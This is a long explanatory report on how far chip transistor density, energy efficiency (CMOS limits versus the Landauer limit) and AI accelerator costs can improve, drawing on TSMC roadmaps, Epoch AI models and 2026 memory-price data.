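N2 is unlikely to reverse this. It puts only 15% more transistors on a typical chip than N3E, so each transistor is cheaper only if a wafer costs less than 15% more. A widely reported price of $30,000 a wafer is over 50% more than Jones's estimate for the previous generation, and would make each transistor at least 30% more expensive. Jones thinks large customers will pay less than $30,000.

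### Memory cells shrank least

Much of a modern chip is static random-access memory (SRAM), which keeps data close to the circuits that use it. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit. The cell works only if those transistors are closely matched, and small random differences between them matter more as the transistors shrink.

TSMC's SRAM cell took up 0.027 square micrometers (millionths of a square millimeter) at N7, according to Jones. 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026), a Chinese news report, says it shrank to about 0.021 at N5 in 2020 and stayed that size through N3 and N2. TSMC gives a size below 0.017 for A14 in a paper it will present on December 12, 2026, according to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026).

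Memory density kept rising during the stall because engineers trimmed the circuits around the cells. At N7, a square millimeter of memory held 25 million bits, and the cells filled about 68% of the area. A14 will hold 48 million, 1.28 times as many as N2P, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026). The cells will then fill about 82% of the area, leaving little to trim. From N7 to A14, memory density will have risen 1.9-fold and logic density 4.3-fold.

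This difference limits how much denser the whole chip can get. If logic takes up half of a chip's area and nothing else shrinks, even infinitely small logic would only double the overall density. A 1.2-fold gain in logic density, like N2's, would raise it by 9%.

### What remains on the roadmap

Gate-all-around transistors are already in production. When a transistor's channel, the path the current takes, gets very short, the voltage at its far end also lowers the barrier that blocks current, and the transistor leaks. The standard remedy was the FinFET, in which the gate covers three sides of an upright fin of silicon. N2 replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each surrounded by the gate, as TechSpot explains. This gives the gate better control, so the transistor can be shorter or run at a lower voltage, which contributes to N2's 25% to 30% power saving. Samsung made the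 same change one generation earlier, and Jones says it closed most of its gap in power with TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

Backside power delivery is the next large change. On older chips, power and signal wires share the front of the chip. Moving the power wires to the back leaves more room for signal wires and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. TSMC expects its A16 process, which is essentially N2P with this change, to run 8–10% faster or use 15–20% less power. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update* puts the density gain at 7–10% and adds that chip designers will have extra work. Intel already uses backside power in its 18A process, according to Wccftech. IT之家 reports that TSMC will begin volume production of A16 around the end of 2026, with the first chips about a year later and Nvidia reportedly the first customer.

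The steps planned for 2029 are smaller. TSMC (2026) announced that A13 will take up 6% less area than A14, and that A12 will add backside power to A14. According to IT之家's account of its roadmap, TSMC says A12 will be 2.3 times as energy-efficient as N3P, an improved version of N3E.

Three further changes are less certain.

CMOS logic uses transistors in complementary pairs. Stacking the two transistors in each pair could double density, according to Constantin, but TSMC's published roadmap through 2029 doesn't include this. Stacking would reduce the energy per switch only by shortening the wires, so a chip with twice the density would produce up to twice as much heat per square millimeter.

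**High-NA lithography.** Chipmakers print circuit patterns with light, and the finest line they can print is proportional to the light's wavelength divided by the numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines for the most advanced chips. Its newest ones raise the NA from 0.33 to 0.55, which allows lines 1.7 times finer and, at best, patterns 2.8 times denser. Older machines can also print fine lines by exposing a wafer several times, and TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) says that TSMC plans to make its A13 and A12 chips without high-NA machines. ASML's chief technology officer said in 2022 that he had long suspected high-NA would be the last increase in NA (quoted by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders).

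**Atom-thin channels.** Constantin cites a 2015 estimate that a silicon transistor's gate can't be shorter than 4 to 5 nanometers. A gate controls the current much better in a channel one layer of atoms thick, so the transistor can be shorter. Researchers at Tsinghua University made such a transistor from graphene and molybdenum disulfide, with a gate 0.34 nanometers long. Nobody knows how to put hundreds of billions of these transistors on a chip, so there is no reliable estimate of the gain.

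Even if stacking and high-NA lithography both delivered their full theoretical gains, density would rise about 5.6-fold.

### When will shrinking end?

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022, forecast that shrinking would end around 2030. The argument has three steps:

1. In data on 1,948 graphics chips released from 2006 to 2021, two features accounted for 95% of the variation in speed: the number of processing cores and the size in the node's name.
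2. That size keeps falling at its past rate, halving about every five years, until it reaches a physical limit. Epoch AI assumed that the limit can't be below about 0.7 nanometers, the width of the fin in a 2020 laboratory transistor and only slightly more than the 0.5-nanometer repeating unit of a silicon crystal. It thought the limit was probably higher, with a median of 1.5 nanometers.
3. After that, chips gain speed only by using fewer transistors for each core, until cores can't get any simpler.

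The median forecast is that transistors will stop shrinking in 2030 and all progress will stop in 2033, with the top chips doing between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s. That ceiling covers only 32-bit arithmetic and excludes Tensor Cores, which do nearly all AI computation. Rubin's 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits therefore doesn't contradict it, but shows that the ceiling is of little use for predicting AI performance.

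The second step is the weakest, because it treats the node's name as a length. Epoch AI acknowledged that the two differ but found that they had moved together in the past, which is no longer true. If lengths shrank in line with the labels from N5 to A14, TSMC's "1.4-nanometer" process, logic density would rise about 13-fold instead of 2.3-fold. By its label, A14 will pass Epoch AI's median limit in 2028, yet its transistors will still be about 50 nanometers apart. The limit for the thinnest part of a transistor may well be 0.7 nanometers, but that doesn't determine how closely transistors can be packed.

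Epoch AI also cited a more optimistic estimate from 2021, that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold. One reason for optimism was that density had doubled every two and a half years for half a century, a total gain of about a million-fold, while experts repeatedly predicted that the growth would stop. The industry's roadmap implied about a billion transistors per square millimeter by 2028, some 20 times the density of Nvidia's chips at the time. Manufacturers could then stack layers. A block of silicon 30 millimeters square and 4 millimeters thick, with a hundred layers at that density, would hold about 100 trillion transistors. Each transistor would still have 2 billion atoms, so physical limits would remain far off.

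Since then, density has fallen well behind that trend. Doubling every two and a half years would have given a ninefold gain from 2020 to 2028, four times the gain TSMC plans. The company's figures imply about 0.4 billion logic transistors per square millimeter for A14, less than half the roadmap's figure. Transistor counts on Nvidia's chips have grown faster, doubling every 3.7 years, from 54 billion on the A100's single piece of silicon to 168 billion on each of Rubin's two.

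Both forecasts assumed that transistors would keep shrinking at the old pace until they reached a limit. Instead, shrinking slowed while transistors were still far larger than atoms, and it will probably continue slowly past 2030. The slowdown is due more to the difficulty of controlling leakage, printing finer patterns and shrinking memory at an acceptable price than to the size of an atom.

Stacking is at an early stage. TSMC plans to offer A14 chips stacked on other A14 chips in 2029. To make larger AI processors, it mainly places more silicon side by side, with room for about ten large computing chips in one package by 2028. The added silicon makes a processor faster but doesn't make each transistor cheaper or more efficient.

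Heat is the main obstacle to stacking many more layers, and the optimistic estimate didn't cover energy efficiency. Each of Rubin's two large pieces of silicon uses about 1,000 watts. A hundred layers at the same power would produce about 100 kilowatts of heat in a block the size of a postage stamp.

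## How close is silicon to its physical floor?

Transistors began shrinking more slowly while they were still far larger than atoms, so the slowdown in manufacturing is weak evidence of how far energy efficiency can improve. Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat a computer releases when it discards information, and silicon chips use energy in other ways that make their own minimum much higher. The most detailed public estimate is that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of five.

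### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release heat. Before the erasure, a memory cell may be in either of two states, and afterward it is in one known state. The cell's entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least that much, and they gain it as heat:

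E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Ordinary logic erases bits routinely because many of its gates have fewer outputs than inputs. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one, and when the output is 0, there is no record of which of three possible input pairs produced it. The limit doesn't apply to computing that avoids erasing bits.

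An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation, or 240 million times the Landauer limit. Much of that gap exists because each operation involves many transistors. The chip has 80 billion transistors running at 1.83 billion cycles a second, and typically about a tenth of them switch in each cycle. Dividing its 700 watts among those switches gives about 5 × 10^-17 joules each, or about 17,000 times the limit.

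### Reliability, speed and wires

A bit held in place by only the Landauer energy, kT ln 2, would be too unreliable to use. As with leakage, the chance that heat carries the bit over an energy barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT), which is one half for a barrier of kT ln 2. An H100's transistors together go through about 5 × 10^27 cycles a year. If each cycle is one chance of an error, the barrier must be about 64 kT to keep the expected number of errors to one a year. That is 2.6 × 10^-19 joules, or roughly 90 times the Landauer limit.

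Designers could instead use less energy and correct the resulting errors, but this gains little. Agarwal, Cook and colleagues found correction methods that lower the minimum energy only about twofold compared with existing methods (*Energy efficiency limits of logic and memory*). Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues modeled bits made from chains of simple CMOS circuits that stabilize each other (*Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series*, 2026). Longer chains flipped by accident less often, but raising the voltage made a bit equally stable and produced less heat than lengthening the chain.

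Landauer's minimum also assumes infinitely slow erasure. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) shows that the work above this minimum is inversely proportional to the time allowed, so halving the time doubles the extra work.

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of most computers, can't reach the Landauer limit even if its bits are erased arbitrarily slowly. It stores each bit as charge on a capacitor behind a transistor. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (Shimizu, Chida and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a silicon cell in which single electrons could be counted. The researchers erased the cell about 2,000 times and added up the heat from each electron's movement. The cell always released more heat than the Landauer limit, and its efficiency fell as the erasures became more reliable. Each erasure began by connecting the capacitor,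 which was in one of two charged states, to a wire at a voltage between those of the two states. Charge then flowed in or out, releasing the same heat however slowly the transistor let it through. The researchers think this constraint applies widely, since most circuits are built from transistors and capacitors.

Charging wires takes a lot of energy in practice. Shrinking a wire and the gaps around it in proportion leaves its capacitance per unit of length unchanged. *Solid-state transcapacitor, a new gain element for logic, memory and interconnects* (2026) makes the same point about the links between processors and memory, where the energy per unit of length depends on a physical constant, the relative spacing of the wires and the square of the voltage. Wires on a chip usually have a capacitance of about 2 × 10^-10 farads per meter, so charging and discharging one millimeter of wire at 0.7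 volts uses 10^-13 joules, or about 34 million times the Landauer limit.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected typical energy costs for modern chips.

| Step | Energy (picojoules, or 10^-12 J) |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.0001–0.1 |
| One 16-bit operation | about 0.15 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | about 5 |
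| Sending one bit off the chip | 1–10 |

On these figures, reading a 16-bit number from DRAM takes about 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it.

### A model of the most efficient possible chip

Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI, wanted an upper limit on FLOP per joule that would be right to within a factor of ten. Their model covers chips that are digital, store information as electric charge, erase bits freely and keep memory separate from logic. It adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

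E = (Q × N_T) + (C × L × N × V²)

Here E is the energy of one operation, and the table explains the other symbols. The geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of a range's two ends. It suits ranges that span factors of ten.

| Quantity | Range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.73 × 10^-19 J |
| Switches per operation, N_T | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
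| Wire capacitance per meter, C | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | 6.32 × 10^-11 F |
| Average wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 48.7 nm |
| Wires charged per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

Earlier estimates of switching energy range from about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, mostly to allow for reliability.

Ho and colleagues estimated the number of switches per operation from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. The circuit needs 368 transistors, which they rounded down to 300 because a design optimized as a whole might need fewer. Their lower estimate of 30 switches assumes that only a tenth of the transistors switch. Their upper estimate of 3,000 assumes that controlling the calculation raises the transistor count tenfold and that few transistors stay idle. They checked the tenfold overhead against the H100, which has about 148,000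 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. Even if only a third of those serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times the roughly 4,800 that a 16-bit multiplier alone would need.

Each time a transistor switches, one wire is charged. They worked backward from the H100's power to get a wire length of about 240 nanometers, five times the spacing of transistor gates in a 3-nanometer process. They assumed the wire would remain five times the gate spacing as that spacing shrank to somewhere between 38 nanometers, the industry roadmap's projection for 2037, and 2.5 nanometers, an estimate based on the smallest transistor that might work.

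The voltage range is a compromise between several limits. In theory a CMOS gate can work at 36 millivolts, but a transistor then carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Studies found that real circuits use the least energy at around 0.2 volts, because leakage grows below that. Another analysis concluded that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

With every quantity at its midpoint, the calculation is:

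1. Switching takes 1.73 × 10^-19 × 300 = 5.2 × 10^-17 joules.
2. Wires take 6.32 × 10^-11 × 4.87 × 10^-8 × 300 × 0.245² = 5.5 × 10^-17 joules.
3. The total is 1.07 × 10^-16 joules, which gives about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/J.

Ho and colleagues then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each quantity at random from its range. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J, about half the midpoint result, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. The mean is lower because the energies of the wires and switches add, so when a draw makes one unusually high, a low value for the other can't offset it.

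These figures are for 4-bit numbers. The size of the simplest multiplication circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should need 16 times as much energy. That puts the 16-bit mean at 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J.

### About 200 times the H100

The H100 does 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 16 bits, and the mean estimate of the limit is 207 times higher. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold, which Ho and colleagues summarize as 50 to 1,000. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true limit has about a one-in-three chance of lying outside that range.

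In the midpoint case, such a chip is about 400 times as efficient as the H100. A factor of three comes from needing fewer switches, and the rest comes from using about 130 times less energy on each switch and its wire. That would require lowering the voltage from about 0.7 to 0.24 volts, making the average wire a fifth as long, and cutting the wire's capacitance per meter by two-thirds.

None of these is on the way. Making wires a fifth as long would require packing transistors about 24 times as densely, whereas TSMC's nodes from 2020 to 2028 raise logic density 2.3-fold. Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of wires stayed about the same in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, and the 2022 roadmap projects no improvement for another 15 years. The 200-fold figure is therefore an estimate of what physics would allow if engineers solved these problems, not a forecast that they will.

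### The 100,000-fold gain against the ceiling

A chip 100,000 times as efficient as the H100 would do 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/J, which is nearly 500 times the model's 16-bit mean, or 3.8 standard deviations above it. Even with every quantity at the most favorable end of its range, the model gives only about 6 × 10^16 FLOP/J at 16 bits, less than half of what is needed.

At 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/J, each operation can use 7 × 10^-18 joules. A 16-bit multiplier with 4,800 transistors, a tenth of them switching, would have 1.5 × 10^-20 joules for each switch, assuming its wires used no energy. That is only about five times the Landauer limit, and at that energy heat alone would cause an error in roughly one switch in 36.

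The target is much closer to the 4-bit mean, at about 30 times the mean, or 2.1 standard deviations above it. A 4-bit multiplier with 30 switches could use 2.4 × 10^-19 joules per switch, which is enough for reliable operation but again leaves nothing for wires. However, this compares a future chip doing 4-bit arithmetic with a 2022 chip doing 16-bit arithmetic. By the model's own rule, a factor of 16 in the apparent gain comes from doing a smaller, less exact calculation. Using 4-bit numbers does save that energy where a neural network works equally well with them, but developers can make this gain only once, and current chips already provide much of it.

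If a third of the $25 an hour goes to electricity, the energy gain required under Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures is only about 1,200-fold to 12,000-fold. The lower figure is about one standard deviation above the 16-bit mean, so it may be within reach of CMOS, while the higher figure is two and a half standard deviations above. They forecast a 10- to 100-fold hardware gain by 2043, which is below the mean ceiling.

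### Forethought's higher ceiling

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a much larger figure. Forethought reasoned that an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it must erase at least eight bits, or about ten with a small allowance for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, that permits 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Forethought put current chips at about 10^13 FLOP/J, which leaves room for a gain of roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude, or three-million-fold.

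This doesn't conflict with the 200-fold figure, which Forethought itself uses as the limit for the current kind of chip. The larger estimate covers any technology that erases bits, however it is built. At 8 bits, the Landauer-based ceiling is about 30,000 times the CMOS mean, and the model's midpoints show roughly where that factor comes from:

- A CMOS circuit makes about 1,200 switches for an 8-bit operation instead of ten erasures, a factor of 120.
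- Each switch uses about 60 times the Landauer energy.
- Charging the wires doubles the total.
- Uncertainty about the quantities lowers the simulated mean by another factor of two.

Assuming only ten erasures is also optimistic, because a circuit would have to carry out nearly all its intermediate steps without erasing anything, which ordinary logic gates can't do. But the estimate shows that thermodynamics doesn't forbid a 100,000-fold gain, since Forethought's ceiling is about 200 times higher. Reaching that gain would take a different kind of switch or logic.

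### Weak points in the model

Ho and colleagues called their work a first pass, and several of its simplifications make the ceiling look higher than it probably is.

Ho and colleagues left out leakage because they calculated that 80 billion modern transistors might leak only about 0.01 watts in total. That is hard to reconcile with the low voltages in their estimate, because modern transistors leak so little only by turning on at a fairly high voltage. Lowering the voltage by 60 millivolts cuts the current by a factor of ten at most, so if the whole swing is 0.1 volts, a transistor that is off still carries at least a fiftieth of its full current. They acknowledge that leakage is negligible only if the voltage stays high enough, and list this as something to improve. Fixing the voltage at 0.5 volts and keeping their other midpoints would cut the midpoint result from 9.3 × 10^15 to 3.5 × 10^15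 FLOP/J.

The wire lengths are also rough estimates. The 240-nanometer figure assumes that the H100 runs at one volt and spends all 700 watts on charging wires. At 0.7 volts, the same calculation gives wires twice as long. Subtracting the power used for other things would shorten them. How far wires can shrink matters more. If the wires, capacitance and voltage stop at the roadmap's projections and everything else is at its midpoint, the 16-bit ceiling is only about ten times the H100's efficiency.

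Memory may matter most. The model counts only short wires like those inside an arithmetic unit, so it leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from memory chips. At the mean 16-bit ceiling, an operation takes 3.4 × 10^-15 joules, while reading one 16-bit number from today's DRAM takes about 8 × 10^-11 joules. A chip would have to do more than 20,000 operations for each number it fetched to keep memory from using more energy than arithmetic. Nvidia's Rubin does about 400 when it runs at its top 16-bit speed and reads memory at its full rate, which Nvidia gives as 19.2 trillion bytes a second. If the energy of reading memory never improved and a chip kept that ratio, perfect arithmetic would make the chip only about four times as efficient as the H100.

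One simplification instead makes the 16-bit estimate too low. Dividing by 16 to convert from 4 bits to 16 assumes that energy grows with the square of a number's length, but the energy needed to move a number grows only in proportion to its length. Rubin's dense 4-bit speed is just under nine times its 16-bit speed. If all the energy grew in proportion to length, the 16-bit mean would be 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J, about 840 times the H100. The 100,000-fold target would still be over 100 times higher.

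### Other estimates and the chips of 2026

Estimates from outside Epoch AI are mostly lower. In *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues put the energy use of the computers of their day at only 100 to 10,000 times a limit of about kT per operation. They reviewed the justification for that limit because so small a gap suggests that efficiency gains must soon slow. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) says that conventional CMOS is only about ten times away from its ultimate limits in low-level energy efficiency. Ho and colleagues' model gives a similar result with the roadmap's wires and voltage, so the disagreement between 10-fold and 200-fold may be largely about how far engineers can go beyond the roadmap.

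*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) assigns the range from 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation (10^15 to 10^13 FLOP/J) to devices beyond digital CMOS. The 100-femtojoule boundary is too pessimistic for short number formats, because Rubin, a digital CMOS chip, already uses only about 51 to 66 femtojoules per 4-bit operation.

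*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the estimate by Ho and colleagues as its limit for CMOS. Its range, 1.6 × 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/J, covers two standard deviations either side of the mean for 4-bit arithmetic. The 100,000-fold target is above the top of that range, and the limit for 16-bit arithmetic, which the target is for, would be lower.

The next table compares the model's mean estimates with the Rubin chip, using Nvidia's figures for dense speed and the chip's power rating of 1,800 to 2,300 watts. The 8-bit ceiling follows the same square rule.

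| Number format | Mean ceiling (FLOP/J) | Rubin (FLOP/J) | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.7–2.2 × 10^12 | 130- to 170-fold |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 | 7.6–9.7 × 10^12 | 120- to 150-fold |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 15–19 × 10^12 | 240- to 310-fold |

AI chips have recently become about a third more efficient each year. If that pace continued, a 150-fold gain would take nearly 18 years, and chips would reach the mean ceiling in about 2044. Better transistors alone, at the 15% a year that TSMC's plans imply, would take about 36 years to deliver the same gain. If Sandia's tenfold estimate is right and applies to whole chips, improving by a third a year from the H100's release would use up that gain by about 2031.

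## What does AI computing cost to make and run, and how far could the cost fall?

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing today, so how far the total can fall depends first on how much the hardware costs to make and how much sellers mark it up.

### Where the price of an accelerator goes

The most detailed public cost breakdown is for the B200, Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares that production cost with reported prices of $30,000 to $40,000. The table uses a price of $35,000.

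| Part | Cost | Cents per dollar of price |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 8.3 |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 3.1 |
| Silicon and memory lost in failed packages | about $1,000 | 2.9 |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 2.6 |
| Board, power parts, assembly and testing | about $500 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia's gross margin | $28,600 | 81.7 |

A logic die is a piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The B200 needs two, each 800 square millimeters. Epoch AI assumes a wafer costs $17,000. About 64 dies of this size fit on a wafer, and around 60% of them work (the yield), which leaves 38 good dies at about $450 each.

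Larger dies have lower yields because defects land on the wafer at random. If there are D defects per unit of area, the chance that a die of area A has none is about e^(−DA). At the defect density that gives the B200's dies a 60% yield, dies half as large would have a yield of 77%, but Nvidia would have to join four in each package instead of two.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM chips placed right beside the logic dies so that data reaches them quickly. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of it, at about $15 per gigabyte. Packaging connects the dies and the memory through tiny silicon bridges. When a package fails its test, Nvidia loses everything in it, including dies and memory that worked. The $1,000 estimate for these losses implies that about one package in five fails, but the range is wide, from $420 to $1,700.

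The logic dies TSMC makes account for only about 18% of the cost of making a B200. Shrinking transistors can therefore no longer reduce the cost of a chip much unless memory and packaging get cheaper too.

The gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs, has to cover design. Nvidia's chief executive said its modern GPU designs cost more than $10 billion to develop, according to Tom's Hardware. Spread over the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's model, $10 billion comes to a little over $2,000 a chip, or about a third of the production cost.

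Nvidia's margin across everything it sells is somewhat lower, probably because it earns less on the other parts of a server. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) gives 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October. For the next quarter, Nvidia forecast a margin of 71–72% and operating expenses of about $11 billion on revenue of $130 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). On that forecast, research, sales and administration take about 8% of revenue, leaving Nvidia over 60% before tax.

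The gap between cost and price is similar across the whole industry. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that the AI chips Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon produced in 2025 contained about $53 billion of components. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, 3.7 times as much, according to Epoch AI's sales data, which also include a few Chinese chips.

### Memory prices in 2026

Memory was already the largest component cost before its price rose. Its share of spending on AI chip components grew from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while logic dies stayed at 13–14%. Memory's share grew mainly because each new chip carried more of it.

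In 2026 a shortage made memory much more expensive. In January, TrendForce (2026) put the first-quarter rise in contract prices for ordinary DRAM at 55–60%. In the second quarter, DRAM revenue grew 59.5% while shipments rose only modestly, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*. Price increases then slowed, with forecasts of 13–18% for the third quarter in DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) and 10–15% for the fourth in Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). The first-, third- and fourth-quarter rises alone would roughly double the price.

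HBM prices lagged behind because suppliers set them once a year. Buyers had agreed to some of the 2026 prices before the shortage, at well below 2025 levels, as I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* explains. According to TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026), by early 2026 suppliers were earning less from a wafer of HBM than from one of ordinary server memory, which gave them a strong reason to raise HBM prices for 2027.

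Forecasts of that increase vary. Industry sources said prices could more than double, according to Han's *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (2026). In November, TrendForce expected the newest type, HBM4, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24 to $44 per gigabyte, or 1.6 to 2.9 times what the B200's memory cost. At those prices, the 288 gigabytes of memory on a chip like Nvidia's B300 would cost $6,900 to $12,700, more than an entire B200 cost to make.

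The increase has already reached server prices. The bank Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of 72 Rubin chips costs $7.8 million, including about $2 million of memory, while the research firm Bernstein expects $9.1 million, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data estimates that the equivalent rack of GB200s costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million. At Morgan Stanley's figure, a Rubin rack costs about 2.3 times as much. It does 3.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second and 1.6 times as many 16-bit ones. Speed per dollar is about 30% lower at 16 bits. At 8 bits it is about 1.5 times as high, a gain of about 23% a year over two years. These comparisons mix estimates from different analysts, but they suggest that speed per dollar has improved more slowly in 2026 than the 49% a year measured up to 2025.

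Some of this should reverse, because a shortage raises suppliers' prices more than their costs. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to be rising by no more than 5% a quarter in the second half of 2027. Until then, memory will account for much of what companies spend on AI. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will make up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

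### Why each new node makes wafers more expensive

To print finer patterns, a chipmaker has to add processing steps, expose some layers several times, or buy more expensive lithography machines. A new factory therefore needs more equipment, or more expensive equipment, to produce the same number of wafers.

The price of every wafer includes a share of the factory's cost. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion, processes 50,000 wafers a month and has to pay for itself in five years. It will process 3 million wafers in that time, so the price of each must include about $6,700 for construction, before materials, staff and electricity. If the next factory costs 50% more for the same output, that share rises by about $3,300. The company also has to recover the cost of developing the process, which tends to grow with each node.

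A wafer costs about $17,500 at TSMC's 5-nanometer node and $20,000 at its 3-nanometer node, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data. For N2, the widely reported price is $30,000. Dividing these prices by the density gains that TSMC gives for a typical mixed chip shows what happens to the price of a transistor:

| Step | Wafer price | Density | Price per transistor |
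|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm to 3 nm | +14% | +30% | −12% |
| 3 nm to N2, at $30,000 a wafer | +50% | +15% | +30% |
| Both steps together | +71% | +50% | +15% |

Transistors would cost the same at N2 as at 5 nanometers if an N2 wafer cost about $26,000. Jones expects large customers to pay less than $30,000 per wafer, which could bring the change in cost per transistor over the two steps close to zero.

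These prices include TSMC's profit, so changes in that profit affect the comparison. But if transistors stay at about the same price, cheaper computing has to come from more operations per transistor, cheaper memory and packaging, or lower margins.

### How much of the price is margin?

In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100. The two chips have nearly the same peak performance, but their owners pay about $4,100 for the TPU and $26,000 for an H100 at its 2025 price.

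Google designs its TPUs and buys them from the chip company Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Epoch AI estimates that a v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make and that Broadcom's gross margin is about 60%. Tom's Hardware cites an analyst's estimate of $3,100 for making an H100. These figures divide the 5.9-fold advantage into two parts:

- **Production cost.** An H100 costs about 1.8 times as much to make as a v6e and has about 8% more peak performance. At production cost, the v6e is therefore about 1.6 times as good a value. It also carries much less memory, 32 gigabytes against 80, which accounts for some of the saving.
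- **Margin.** Nvidia sells the H100 for about 8.4 times its production cost, while Google pays about 2.3 times the production cost of a v6e. The ratio of those markups is 3.6.

Multiplying 1.6 by 3.6 gives the 5.9, so most of the advantage comes from Nvidia's larger margin. Even the remaining factor of 1.6 may overstate the advantage for some work, because a large model must be split among more chips when each has less memory. The $4,100 also excludes Google's spending on chip design, and Google adds its own margin when it rents TPUs to others.

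Eliminating chip sellers' margins can lower prices only once. If Nvidia had sold the H100 at its production cost, the price would have fallen 8.4-fold, less than one of the five orders of magnitude in the 100,000-fold target. For the whole industry in 2025, removing the 3.7-fold gap between component costs and chip prices would lower prices by as much as a little over three years of progress at 49% a year. Changes in margins can also distort the measured trend, since a price war would look like faster technical progress until the margins ran out.

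Nvidia's production cost includes the margins of its memory and wafer suppliers, and memory makers were raising theirs in 2026. Nvidia seems to have absorbed part of the increase and passed on the rest. It forecast a lower gross margin, and it reportedly told its biggest customers to expect AI servers to cost 15% more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers*.

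### What a one-gigawatt data center costs each year

In a May 2026 model, Epoch AI estimates that a typical American data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment, all in GB200 racks, costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI converts the construction cost into a yearly charge that covers replacing the equipment when it wears out and the return investors require. The charge is 24% of the purchase price for servers and network equipment and 13% for buildings, which last longer. Adding the operating cost brings the total to about $8.5 billion a year.

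The model's inputs give the cost of electricity:

1. One gigawatt is a million kilowatts. The equipment uses 71% of that on average, or 710,000 kilowatts.
2. Cooling and electrical losses add 14%, which makes 809,000 kilowatts.
3. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the site uses 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours.
4. At 8.34 cents each, these cost $0.59 billion, or 7% of the total.

| Item | Billion dollars a year | Share |
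|---|---|---|
| Servers | 5.1 | 60% |
| Network equipment | about 0.7 | 8% |
| Buildings, cooling and substations | about 1.8 | 21% |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 7% |
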